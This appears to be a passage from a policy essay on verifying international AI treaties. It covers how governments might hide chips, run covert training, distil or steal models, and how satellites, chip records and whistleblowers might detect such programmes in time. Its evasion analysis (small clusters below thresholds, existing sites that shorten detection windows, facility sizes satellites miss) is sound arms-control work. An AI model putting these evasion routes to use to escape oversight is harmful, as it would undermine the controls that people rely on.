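If research remains legal, a modest number of hidden chips adds little to it. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1.3 million each on average. If one such company secretly added 130,000 and used the same share of old and new chips for research, its experimental compute would rise by a tenth. In Cotra's model, its pace of discovery would then rise by about 5 per cent, gaining it less than three weeks in a year. To double its pace this way, it would need to hide nearly 4 million, three times what it started with.

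The same 130,000 chips would be far more useful if a halt had stopped everyone else's research. A hidden laboratory with only those chips, but as many good researchers as the company has, would make discoveries at about a third of the company's old pace. It would gain nearly four months of normal progress every year while the rest of the world made none. Over several years, it could build up a lead without attempting a run large enough to attract attention.

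Very small clusters could contribute too. A set of 16 H100-equivalents, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. A thousand such sets could run about 20,000 experiments of that size in a year, using less than 0.1 per cent of the 2025 stock. The laboratory could reject most of its bad ideas this way, though it would eventually need some bigger tests because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models.

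These comparisons depend on how AI companies divide their chips among uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how much computing power the largest developers use for research, training and running models. Chip counts don't show this division, so under a treaty that relied on them alone, a government could shift many declared chips into research without hiding any.

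### Hidden chips for running copies

Once a violator has trained, bought or stolen a capable model, it can run copies on hidden chips. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with about six for training.

A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to generate one. If an H100 achieves a tenth of its full speed at this work, because it spends most of its time fetching data from memory, it produces 500 tokens a second. That is enough for ten copies of the model working at 50 tokens a second each. On these assumptions, 10,000 hidden chips could run 100,000 copies. A model ten times larger would allow only about one copy per chip, but that would still be 10,000 copies working around the clock.

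Whether a hundred thousand copies would be significant depends on the agreement and on what the copies are used for. Under a warning agreement, the violator could run them legally on declared chips, so it would gain little by hiding some. Under a halt, the copies could do forbidden research for a laboratory short of human researchers. A rival might also worry about the copies searching its software for flaws.

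Scattering the chips hardly hinders this use. Each group needs enough chips to hold the model and exchange text with its operators, but the groups do not need to share training updates. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors at declared sites let, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves while restricting their links to the outside. The group could then run a model but could not usefully join a large training run. This would help a treaty that permits the use of existing models, but it would not limit how many copies a violator could run on chips the inspectors had never found.

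Counting H100-equivalents can also understate how many copies a set of chips could run, because that depends more on memory and the links between chips than on raw speed. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent in the world's stock could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If a treaty set its threshold for hidden chips in H100-equivalents, a violator with newer chips could run far more copies before reaching it.

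## Violations that need little computing power

A treaty that capped large training runs and tracked chips would still leave several ways to gain capability with less computing power. A government could train a permitted model further, train its own model on the answers of a rival's model, steal a finished model, let an existing model work longer on each problem, or secretly look for better training methods. Any of these might shift the strategic balance, but a significance threshold has to be set in a measurable unit, and FLOP is a poor unit for most of them.

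### Further training of a permitted model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection. The developer then refines it in post-training, usually first with examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. To teach reasoning through reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt many problems whose answers a computer can check, and adjusts its parameters to favour whatever led to correct answers. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, attributes the real leaps in capability to this kind of reinforcement learning.

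Outsiders know little about how much compute it takes to train a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the total for DeepSeek-R1, an early Chinese reasoning model, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its figure for OpenAI's o1, the first such model, is a speculative 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which assumes that post-training added relatively little. That assumption looks less safe for newer models. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the best models now need reinforcement learning at scale, and most of the compute for it goes to generating the model's own attempts.

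Scher and colleagues propose limiting post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which is a fortieth of R1's total training compute and about a ten-thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's. Their draft treaty counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Without that rule, a developer could take a model already trained with 10^27 FLOP and legally add nearly 10^24 more. The limit also has to apply to the combined compute of successive runs on the same model, or a developer could do ten runs that each stay just under it.

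A set of 16 H100-equivalents, which the draft would leave unmonitored, could perform 10^23 FLOP in six months at 40 per cent utilisation. Reinforcement learning would probably take longer, because it involves generating text, which uses chips inefficiently. At 10 per cent utilisation, the same set would need two years.

FLOP can therefore serve as a treaty limit for post-training, but it is a poor measure of a violation's military significance. Using 10^23 FLOP to practise cyberattack might improve a model a great deal if it has never practised before, but only a little if it has already had ten times as much practice. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a limit on operations does not establish that the limit addresses the danger. Their verification methods are meant for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, so the methods would miss much of this post-training.

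### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 per cent.

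The table applies the rule of six operations per parameter per token and assumes 40 per cent utilisation. It excludes the computation needed to train the student initially and to generate the teacher's answers.

| Student's parameters | Tokens of teacher's answers | Compute | Time on 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 4 billion | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.4 days |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 22 days |
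| 100 billion | 150 billion | 9 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 months |
| 100 billion | 400 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 14 months |

Only the last run would exceed Scher and colleagues' limit. The draft counts data generation among the methods that need approval, so inspectors could also rule out the second and third runs. The first run is too small for them to check.

Large gains on one test can be misleading, because a student model may learn the tested skill and little else. Based on wider sets of tests, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given capability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If "several" means three to six, this saving equals two to eight months of progress under the conversion used earlier for training runs.

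Most of that benefit goes to developers who are behind, since a student model usually ends up somewhat worse than its teacher. Interconnects describes one exception, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of Claude Opus, the larger model that had helped to train it.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

No treaty forbids distillation, but a 2026 dispute over it resembled one that treaty parties would have. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models in February, and the White House made a similar charge in April. By its own count, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three companies: about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*,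 from the Washington think tank SCSP, cites a later Anthropic count of another 28.8 million, attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

That September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also accused those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it had significantly shortened their development times.

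On 9 September, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The spokesperson promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, reported that Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private talks in July, when they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

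Neither government denied that Chinese companies use distillation, but they disagreed about whether it was legitimate. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing does not clearly support Washington's case. The gap between the best American and Chinese models, as SCSP reads it from a chart of Epoch AI's capability index, fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It then widened to about nine by November 2025, during roughly the first year of the alleged campaigns. It might have widened further without them, since American companies had far more computing power. SCSP warns that benchmarks cannot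 separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

Some details of the advisory are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so its answers could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 23 July *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had reported researchers' complaints that such claims lacked evidence. Moonshot would have had about six weeks to use the data, which is enough time for some post-training but not much else.

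People who train models tend to give distillation a smaller role. The Zyphra author says that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, though Zyphra also distils and so has a reason to defend the practice. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But it does not consider distillation crucial, and doubts that anyone could easily express its effect as a time gap.

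Interconnects also judges that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. At the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far short of the 4 billion that are enough to distil R1. A similar amount of data can teach a model to reason or barely affect one that already can, so a threshold stated in tokens would not distinguish between the two cases.

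The size of the gap gives a rough idea of how much distillation matters. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Raschka's figure for December 2026 was about three months. The two measures are not really comparable, but if distillation explained the whole difference between them, it would have shortened the gap by about four months, or by more if the gap would otherwise have grown. If the sceptics are right, it might have shortened the gap by a few weeks.

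I don't think the public evidence shows whether this is a significant violation. The companies could count exchanges because they ran the models, which gave them better data than inspectors would usually have. To measure the effect, someone would have to retrain the Chinese models without the distilled data, and only the Chinese companies could do that.

A specific use may be easier to judge. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries another Reuters review, of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A rival worried about such a system could assess what it does without working out how much of China's overall progress came from distillation.

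tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that it matters more what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Distillation depends on having a better teacher. If a cap stopped the leader from improving, a follower could keep using distillation to catch up but would need something else to pull far ahead.

### Stolen models

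Someone who steals a model's parameters, or weights, needs no training compute. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A copy of GPT-6 Astra's weights would give the thief a model that took about 10^27 FLOP to train.

Theft is naturally measured in single models, and the significance of stealing one depends on what the thief already has. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Stealing the best closed model might therefore gain the thief about four months, or more if the developer had a better unreleased model. There is very little public evidence about how much theft has contributed to any country's progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer list espionage, distillation and smuggled chips among the ways Chinese developers benefit from American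 work.

Limits on training do not cover the theft of a model, because copying a file is not training. Under a halt, stealing a permitted model would not advance the frontier, but it would give a hidden laboratory a better starting point for further training. Baker and colleagues treat protection against theft as a requirement for verification. Inspectors who can examine a rival's models may also be able to take them, so a badly designed monitoring system could make theft easier.

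### More computation for each answer

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason at greater length or attempt a problem many times. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^*k*,

which passes 95 per cent at 59 attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answers. It does not help with a problem that the model can never solve, and real attempts often repeat the same mistakes.

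Generating the attempts can take a tiny fraction of the computing power used in training. If each attempt takes a million tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP for all 59. Training that model on 10 trillion tokens would have taken 500,000 times as much. At the speed assumed earlier for running copies, a single H100 could generate the attempts in about a day and a half.

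Daley accepts that running reasoning models for longer can add new capabilities without another training run. His warning agreement would not cover this, and he expects parties would have to change what they monitor as the technology changes. Scher and colleagues also leave it out of their training limits, because their draft defines training as changing a model's parameters. They saw the shift towards longer reasoning, which began with o1, as an early sign that large training runs might become less important.

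A limit on total use would not help much, because ordinary customers use far more computation than one strategically important problem might need. Inspectors would instead have to know what the model was working on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on use would be more invasive than controls on training, which is one reason they want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

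### Secret research on algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If one party to a cap secretly found another improvement of that size, its largest legal training run would match a run 7.2 times as large that used its rival's methods. Under the earlier conversion, that party would gain a lead of four to nine months without any training run breaking the cap.

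Monitors might instead count experiments, which account for most of AI companies' compute spending, according to Epoch AI. Many of the most notable innovations came from the companies with the most compute. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, because one good idea can contribute more to it than a thousand failed tests.

Counting researchers has the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, which makes them easier to monitor. Their proposal would also ban the most dangerous work outright. Even so, nobody could say whether a significant violation starts at 20 unauthorised researchers or at 50.

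Rivals can sometimes catch up quickly after someone else's discovery. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. In both cases, though, the developer had publicly shown that the result was possible, which a secret laboratory would not do.

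### The first copy

Nitze's criterion suited missiles partly because a militarily useful force needs many of them. In the SS-20 example, the flights that would probably have found at least one of 50 hidden launchers had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding a single hidden launcher. This hardly mattered, because one launcher would not have changed the military balance.

A trained model is more like the single launcher, except that its owner can make 50 copies in an afternoon. One undetected training run may therefore be enough for a militarily significant violation. Detecting the run afterwards also helps less. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning".

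The usual reply is that a model file has no effect until someone runs it, and running it at strategic scale still takes many chips, about 10,000 for a hundred thousand copies in the earlier example. Monitors would therefore have another chance to notice the violation, and the other parties could still limit its benefit by cutting off the supply of chips. Under a warning agreement, where everyone else keeps training, a stolen or secretly trained model might also lose its advantage within a year.

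This reply is fairly convincing when the danger depends on how much work the copies do. It is weaker when a few copies are enough, for example to break into a particular network. It is weaker still under a halt, where permitted models do not catch up and the first superintelligent copy might itself be the disaster. Cutting off chips would not recover the file either. Inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy its SS-20s, but inspectors who found a forbidden model in one country would not know whether another country already had a copy.

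## Whether a significant violation can be found in time

Nobody can reliably recall a model once someone has copied it, so the parties to an AI agreement would want to discover a secret programme before it finished training its model. Their chances depend on how noticeable the programme is and how much time they have. The Office of Technology Assessment's search for hidden SS-20s shows how to combine these two factors.

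### What a clean search proves

In that example, 229 flights had a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 50 hidden launchers. A government that flew them all and saw no launchers might announce 90 per cent confidence that the Soviets had no significant hidden force. This would mean that if there had been 50 launchers, the flights would have found at least one nine times out of ten. Many listeners would wrongly take it to mean that there was a 10 per cent chance the Soviets had such a force.

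A president would rather know how likely it is that the launchers exist. To calculate this, an analyst must start with an estimate made before the flights. The analyst then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each possible force by the chance that 229 flights would miss it and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. The trusting analyst in the table starts with the estimate described earlier, and the suspicious analyst starts with another estimate that the Office of Technology Assessment tried.

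| Hidden launchers | Chance that 229 flights see none | Trusting analyst, before → after | Suspicious analyst, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% → 31% | 20% → 32% |
| 5 | 80% | 70% → 69% | 50% → 63% |
| 50 | 10% | 5% → 1% | 30% → 5% |

The analysts began 25 percentage points apart on how likely the Soviets were to be hiding a militarily significant force. After a search found nothing, they were four points apart, though both still thought the Soviets were probably hiding five launchers. A search that finds nothing can therefore settle most of a large disagreement about significant cheating.

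Finding a violation can also reveal little about its size. Suppose the 229 flights detect exactly one launcher. The Soviets have certainly cheated, but the trusting analyst's probability of 50 launchers rises only from 5 to 8 per cent, while the probability of five rises to 92 per cent. With 50 launchers in the country, the flights would produce two or three sightings on average, so a single sighting is about equally likely with five launchers or 50. Similarly, inspectors who found one undeclared room of AI chips would have proof of a breach but little idea of its size.

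All these figures assume that the launchers were there from the start. If the Soviets instead installed them steadily over a year, weekly flights would have only the 22 per cent chance given earlier of finding one before the force was complete. Most of that chance comes late in the year, when there are more launchers to find. The chance of finding one in the first 25 weeks is only about 6 per cent, and rivals who needed six months to respond would have to rely on those weeks.

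The flights did badly mainly because the crews did not know where to look. German submarine captains in the Second World War searched about twice as effectively when they had radio intercepts showing the convoys' intended routes. Monitors looking for a secret data centre would also start with some clues, because large numbers of AI chips need electricity and cooling.

### How large a hidden data centre would have to be

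Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Cooling equipment is the main clue. A 10-megawatt facility needs only about 2,000 square metres but must shed as much heat as a far larger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

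The clue quickly becomes less useful below that size. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 has nothing distinctive on the outside. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary commercial customers have similar electricity demand.

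The figure of 10 megawatts agrees with a small test of a program, written by Joshua Clymer, that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so performance could start to drop anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

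A useful search must also avoid too many false alarms. If software checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out a thousand buildings to find one secret data centre. The Office of Technology Assessment found a similar problem when it considered missiles carried on trains. A simple calculation gave each flight about a 4 per cent chance of seeing a given missile train. But a crew would pass an ordinary train every 50 miles or so, and analysts would be reluctant to accuse the Soviets over an ambiguous photograph. Such complications might cut the chance to 2 per cent.

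A data centre would be harder to find if a government were trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger size to be difficult to conceal. The smallest hidden facility that monitors could reliably detect is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten.

Even this rough floor separates the kinds of agreement. By the earlier estimates, a secret run that gained six months under a warning agreement would need about 960,000 H100-equivalents, far above the uncertain range. Under a halt, matching GPT-6 Astra in four months would take 240,000, also above the range, while matching it over two years would take 40,000, which is within it. A six-month lead under a cap of 10^25 FLOP would take only 10,000, at the bottom of the range. Satellites alone might come close to verifying a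 warning agreement, but they could not do so for a low cap.

These comparisons assume that the violator keeps all its chips in one place. Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power, and that some sites are too obscure for its researchers to find.

The floor, measured in computing power, will also rise as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts. It projects that the site will have 904,000 and use 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Power use per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt building would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000 and be no easier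 to spot. This would help a violator only if it could still get new chips.

Epoch AI's success with sites like this one is an imperfect guide to how well treaty monitors would do. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that Epoch AI's analysts compare satellite images with permits and hardware specifications. They mostly study companies that file paperwork and often announce their projects to investors, and a government hiding a data centre would do neither.

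### What chip records and people add

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to six stronger methods. Three of these use hardware: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. These three would mainly show what known chips were doing, and a determined state could probably evade them until engineers had done much more work on them. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Governments could start using these soon, and could find sites that the inspectors did not know about. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these three would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how well they keep it.

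Tracking new chips from the factory would do little about those that had already disappeared. A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, led to a similar estimate. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of open questions, quotes the estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 50,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents out of a stock of 50 million. The project's members disagreed about covert programmes and say they remain very uncertain. If the upper figures are right, a violator could keep enough chips to match GPT-6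 Astra in four months, but would have to run them in a data centre large enough to attract attention.

American export controls provide a real-world test of how well investigators find missing chips. If Epoch AI's range for total smuggling is right, investigators had found signs of between a fifth and nearly all of the smuggling by the end of 2025. At the median estimate, they had found signs of a little under half.

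Investigators often found smuggling late. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It published this in September 2026, at least eight months after the last shipment and possibly more than three years after the first. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 270 H100s at the price in the smuggling deal described earlier. Tracing such small shipments is impressive, but under an agreement the chips could have finished a training run before the finding was published. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner.

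Whistleblowers could give much faster warning. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests copying the American financial regulator, the SEC, which offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues think people working on a secret superintelligence project might also come forward because they are afraid of what they are building.

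The number of people involved makes a large difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows about a programme has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in any month. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 per cent a month.

If only ten people know about a violation, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is about 5 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because a government would choose people it trusted, and if one person feared punishment, the rest would too. But a large data centre involves builders, electricians and suppliers as well as researchers, so the group is hard to keep small.

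Research on algorithms can involve far fewer people and chips. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, it is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace. An early study cited by the MIRI researcher found that about two-thirds of recent innovations had used less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments. More hopefully, the same researcher's gut estimate is that algorithmic progress would drop to about a third of its present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. Intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of 500 people, but this would matter less and less as AI systems took over more of the research.

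Several weak methods can add up to a fairly strong one. The Office of Technology Assessment imagined an aircraft whose camera would find 80 per cent of the launchers in its view and whose radar would find 40 per cent. Together they would miss only 12 per cent (0.2 × 0.6) and find 88 per cent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) recommends combining methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. If satellites had a 5 per cent chance of revealing a secret AI programme in a given month, informants 3 per cent and chip records 2 per cent, the combined chance would be just under 10 per cent.

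That multiplication is valid only if the methods fail independently, and they might not. A small programme would be harder to photograph and would also have fewer potential informants and fewer missing chips.

### How much time there is

A monthly chance of detection is useful only if the violation lasts for enough months. Monitors can begin to notice a secret programme when its owner starts building the site. They have to succeed early enough for the other parties to respond before the model is finished. The time available is therefore

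detection window = construction time + training time − response time.

If monitors have a chance *p* of discovering the programme in each month of a window *W* months long, the chance that they discover it in time is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*W*.

The following two cases are hypothetical, with invented inputs. In the first, a government builds a new data centre for its secret run. In the second, it uses a building and chips it already has.

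| | New site | Existing site |
|---|---|---|
| Construction or preparation | 10 months | 1 month |
| Training | 6 months | 6 months |
| Response time | 4 months | 4 months |
| Detection window | 12 months | 3 months |
| Monthly chance of detection | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of detection in time | 72% | 9% |

The existing site is harder to find in time because there is less to notice and less time to notice it. If monitors still had a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month, their chance of finding it in time would be 27 per cent. The short window therefore accounts for most of the difference between the cases.

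Neither case meets the usual nuclear standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. To reach 90 per cent, monitors would need a monthly chance of detection of about 17 per cent at the new site and 54 per cent at the existing one.

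The parties could also respond faster. Cutting the response time at the existing site from four months to one would double the window for detection to six months and raise the chance of timely detection from 9 to 17 per cent. Doubling the monthly chance of detection to 6 per cent would raise it by the same amount. When detection is unlikely, doubling the monthly chance has almost the same effect as doubling the window, so a government deciding where to spend money should compare satellites with plans for a quick response.

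Assuming a constant monthly chance of detection probably overstates how well monitors would do at the new site, because a building under construction, like the growing force of SS-20s, offers little to see at first. If the monthly chance rose steadily from zero to 10 per cent over the year, it would average 5 per cent, and the chance of timely detection would fall from 72 to about 46 per cent.

A violator might reduce the monthly chance of detection by using fewer chips for longer, but this would also lengthen the window for timely detection. Suppose that a government under a halt already has its chips installed and that its rivals need three months to respond. With 240,000 H100-equivalents, it could match GPT-6 Astra in four months, which would leave the monitors one month to notice the site in time. If they had a 30 per cent monthly chance of noticing so large a site, their chance of timely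 detection would also be 30 per cent. With 40,000 H100-equivalents, the run would take two years and the window would be 21 months. Even if the monthly chance were only 2 per cent, the monitors would have about a 35 per cent chance of timely detection. The slower run would therefore not help this violator much, and its chips would be wearing out in the meantime.

A government can use the same numbers to judge how reassured it should be when its monitors find nothing. Suppose it initially sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival has started a secret programme. If monitoring would have found the programme 72 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 3 per cent, but if monitoring would have found it only 9 per cent of the time, the chance falls only from 10 to about 9 per cent.

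The chance of timely detection also affects whether cheating is worth attempting. If the other parties always stop and punish a violator they catch in time, then at a 72 per cent chance of being caught, cheating is worthwhile only when the prize is more than about two and a half times the penalty. At a 9 per cent chance, a prize worth a tenth of the penalty is enough.

The AI Futures Project uses this kind of reasoning in *AI 2040*. To win, a covert project would have to remain undetected and also progress fast enough. *AI 2040* puts the chance of both at less than 10 per cent in its scenario and concludes that China would not think the attempt worthwhile. One reader objected that China might gain by slowing the United States down, even if its own covert project never won. The objection has some force. If the agreement already gives China most of what it wants, China might think it has little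 to lose by also running a covert project, unless discovery would end the agreement and that benefit with it.

### What a timely response could do

Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine what should happen after monitors detect a violation. But each month needed to respond leaves monitors one month less to detect it. For AI, a response is timely if it prevents the violator from finishing the model, or at least from gaining much by using it.

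The proposal by Scher and colleagues includes challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site. If these confirmed a violation, the other parties could respond with measures that, according to MIRI, range from diplomacy and sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure. The milder responses are slow. In the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, the United States had only begun to consider military responses four years after it first raised concerns. Sanctions might prevent a government from buying more chips, but they would not stop a training run on chips it already had.

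Parties could save time by agreeing in advance on what counts as proof. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation, and that nuclear non-proliferation practice already presumes the worst in such cases. The other parties could then act on a refusal without first establishing what the inspectors would have found.

Switching off the chips would be quicker than imposing sanctions. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator at a monitored data centre could cut the power to every chip from a single point. But if a government were breaking the agreement in its own data centre, it would have to order the shutdown itself, or outsiders would need some means of forcing one. Baker and colleagues worry that devices able to disable chips could be abused, and suggest requiring several parties to approve their use. That safeguard is sensible,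 but it would slow the response, especially if the violator had a vote.

Destroying a site could be quick once leaders had decided to do it. The MIRI researcher argues that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would be willing to attack another country's AI infrastructure even at the risk of military retaliation. Perhaps they would if they were convinced of the danger and sure of the evidence, but it is hard to believe that they would attack a nuclear power over an ambiguous satellite photograph. They would also need to know where the chips were. A gap of 40,000 chips in the accounts might justify sanctions or a demand for inspections, but leaders could not use it to locate the chips.

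If monitors discover the programme only after training has finished, the remaining options depend on the agreement. Under a warning agreement, the other side can speed up its own work. In the earlier example from Daley, a rival needed four months to match a new model once it learned of the project. The deadline for detection is then when the secret model gives its owner a lasting advantage, which could be well after training ends. If that advantage took another six months to emerge in the existing-site example, the detection window would grow from three months to nine, and the chance of timely detection would rise from 9 to 24 per cent.

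The other parties to a cap could suspend it, train a comparable model, and use their best existing models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Cutting off the violator's supply of chips would also help, but only if the model was useful mainly when many copies were run.

Spare chips and experienced researchers would speed up the response under either agreement but, like America's stored warheads, they would also make a breakout easier. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, Tom Davidson similarly criticizes the plan in *AI 2040* for leaving a great deal of computing power that developers could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the rules broke down. One version of the plan would address this by restricting chips more and algorithms less, but each side would then also have less computing power for catching up with a cheater.

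Under a halt, the other parties have to act before the first dangerous model exists, because catching up by building a second superintelligence would add to the danger. The first dangerous model could exist before the planned end of training, because developers normally save working copies of a model along the way. If the model in the existing-site example became dangerous two months early, the detection window would shrink from three months to one, and the chance of finding the programme in time would be 3 per cent.

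## How better algorithms shrink the significant violation

A secret programme that needs 40,000 chips today will need fewer next year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that a violation takes *C* FLOP now, and that better methods divide the compute needed for the same result by *g* every year. After *t* years, the violation takes

*C* / *g*^*t*.

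If training time and utilisation stay the same, the number of chips needed falls in proportion to the compute. A violation that needs 10,000 chips now will need 1,000 after about 2.1 years if *g* is 3, and after one year if *g* is 10.

Better algorithms lower the significance threshold, but they do not change the treaty limit or make a building easier to find. The strictest proposal sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. A legal run could match GPT-6 Astra after 6.3 years if *g* is 3, or after 3 years if *g* is 10.

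### Where the estimates come from

The usual figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, summarised in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared 231 language models by loss and fitted a formula in which the same amounts of parameters and training data count for more each year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That makes *g* about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range of two to six.

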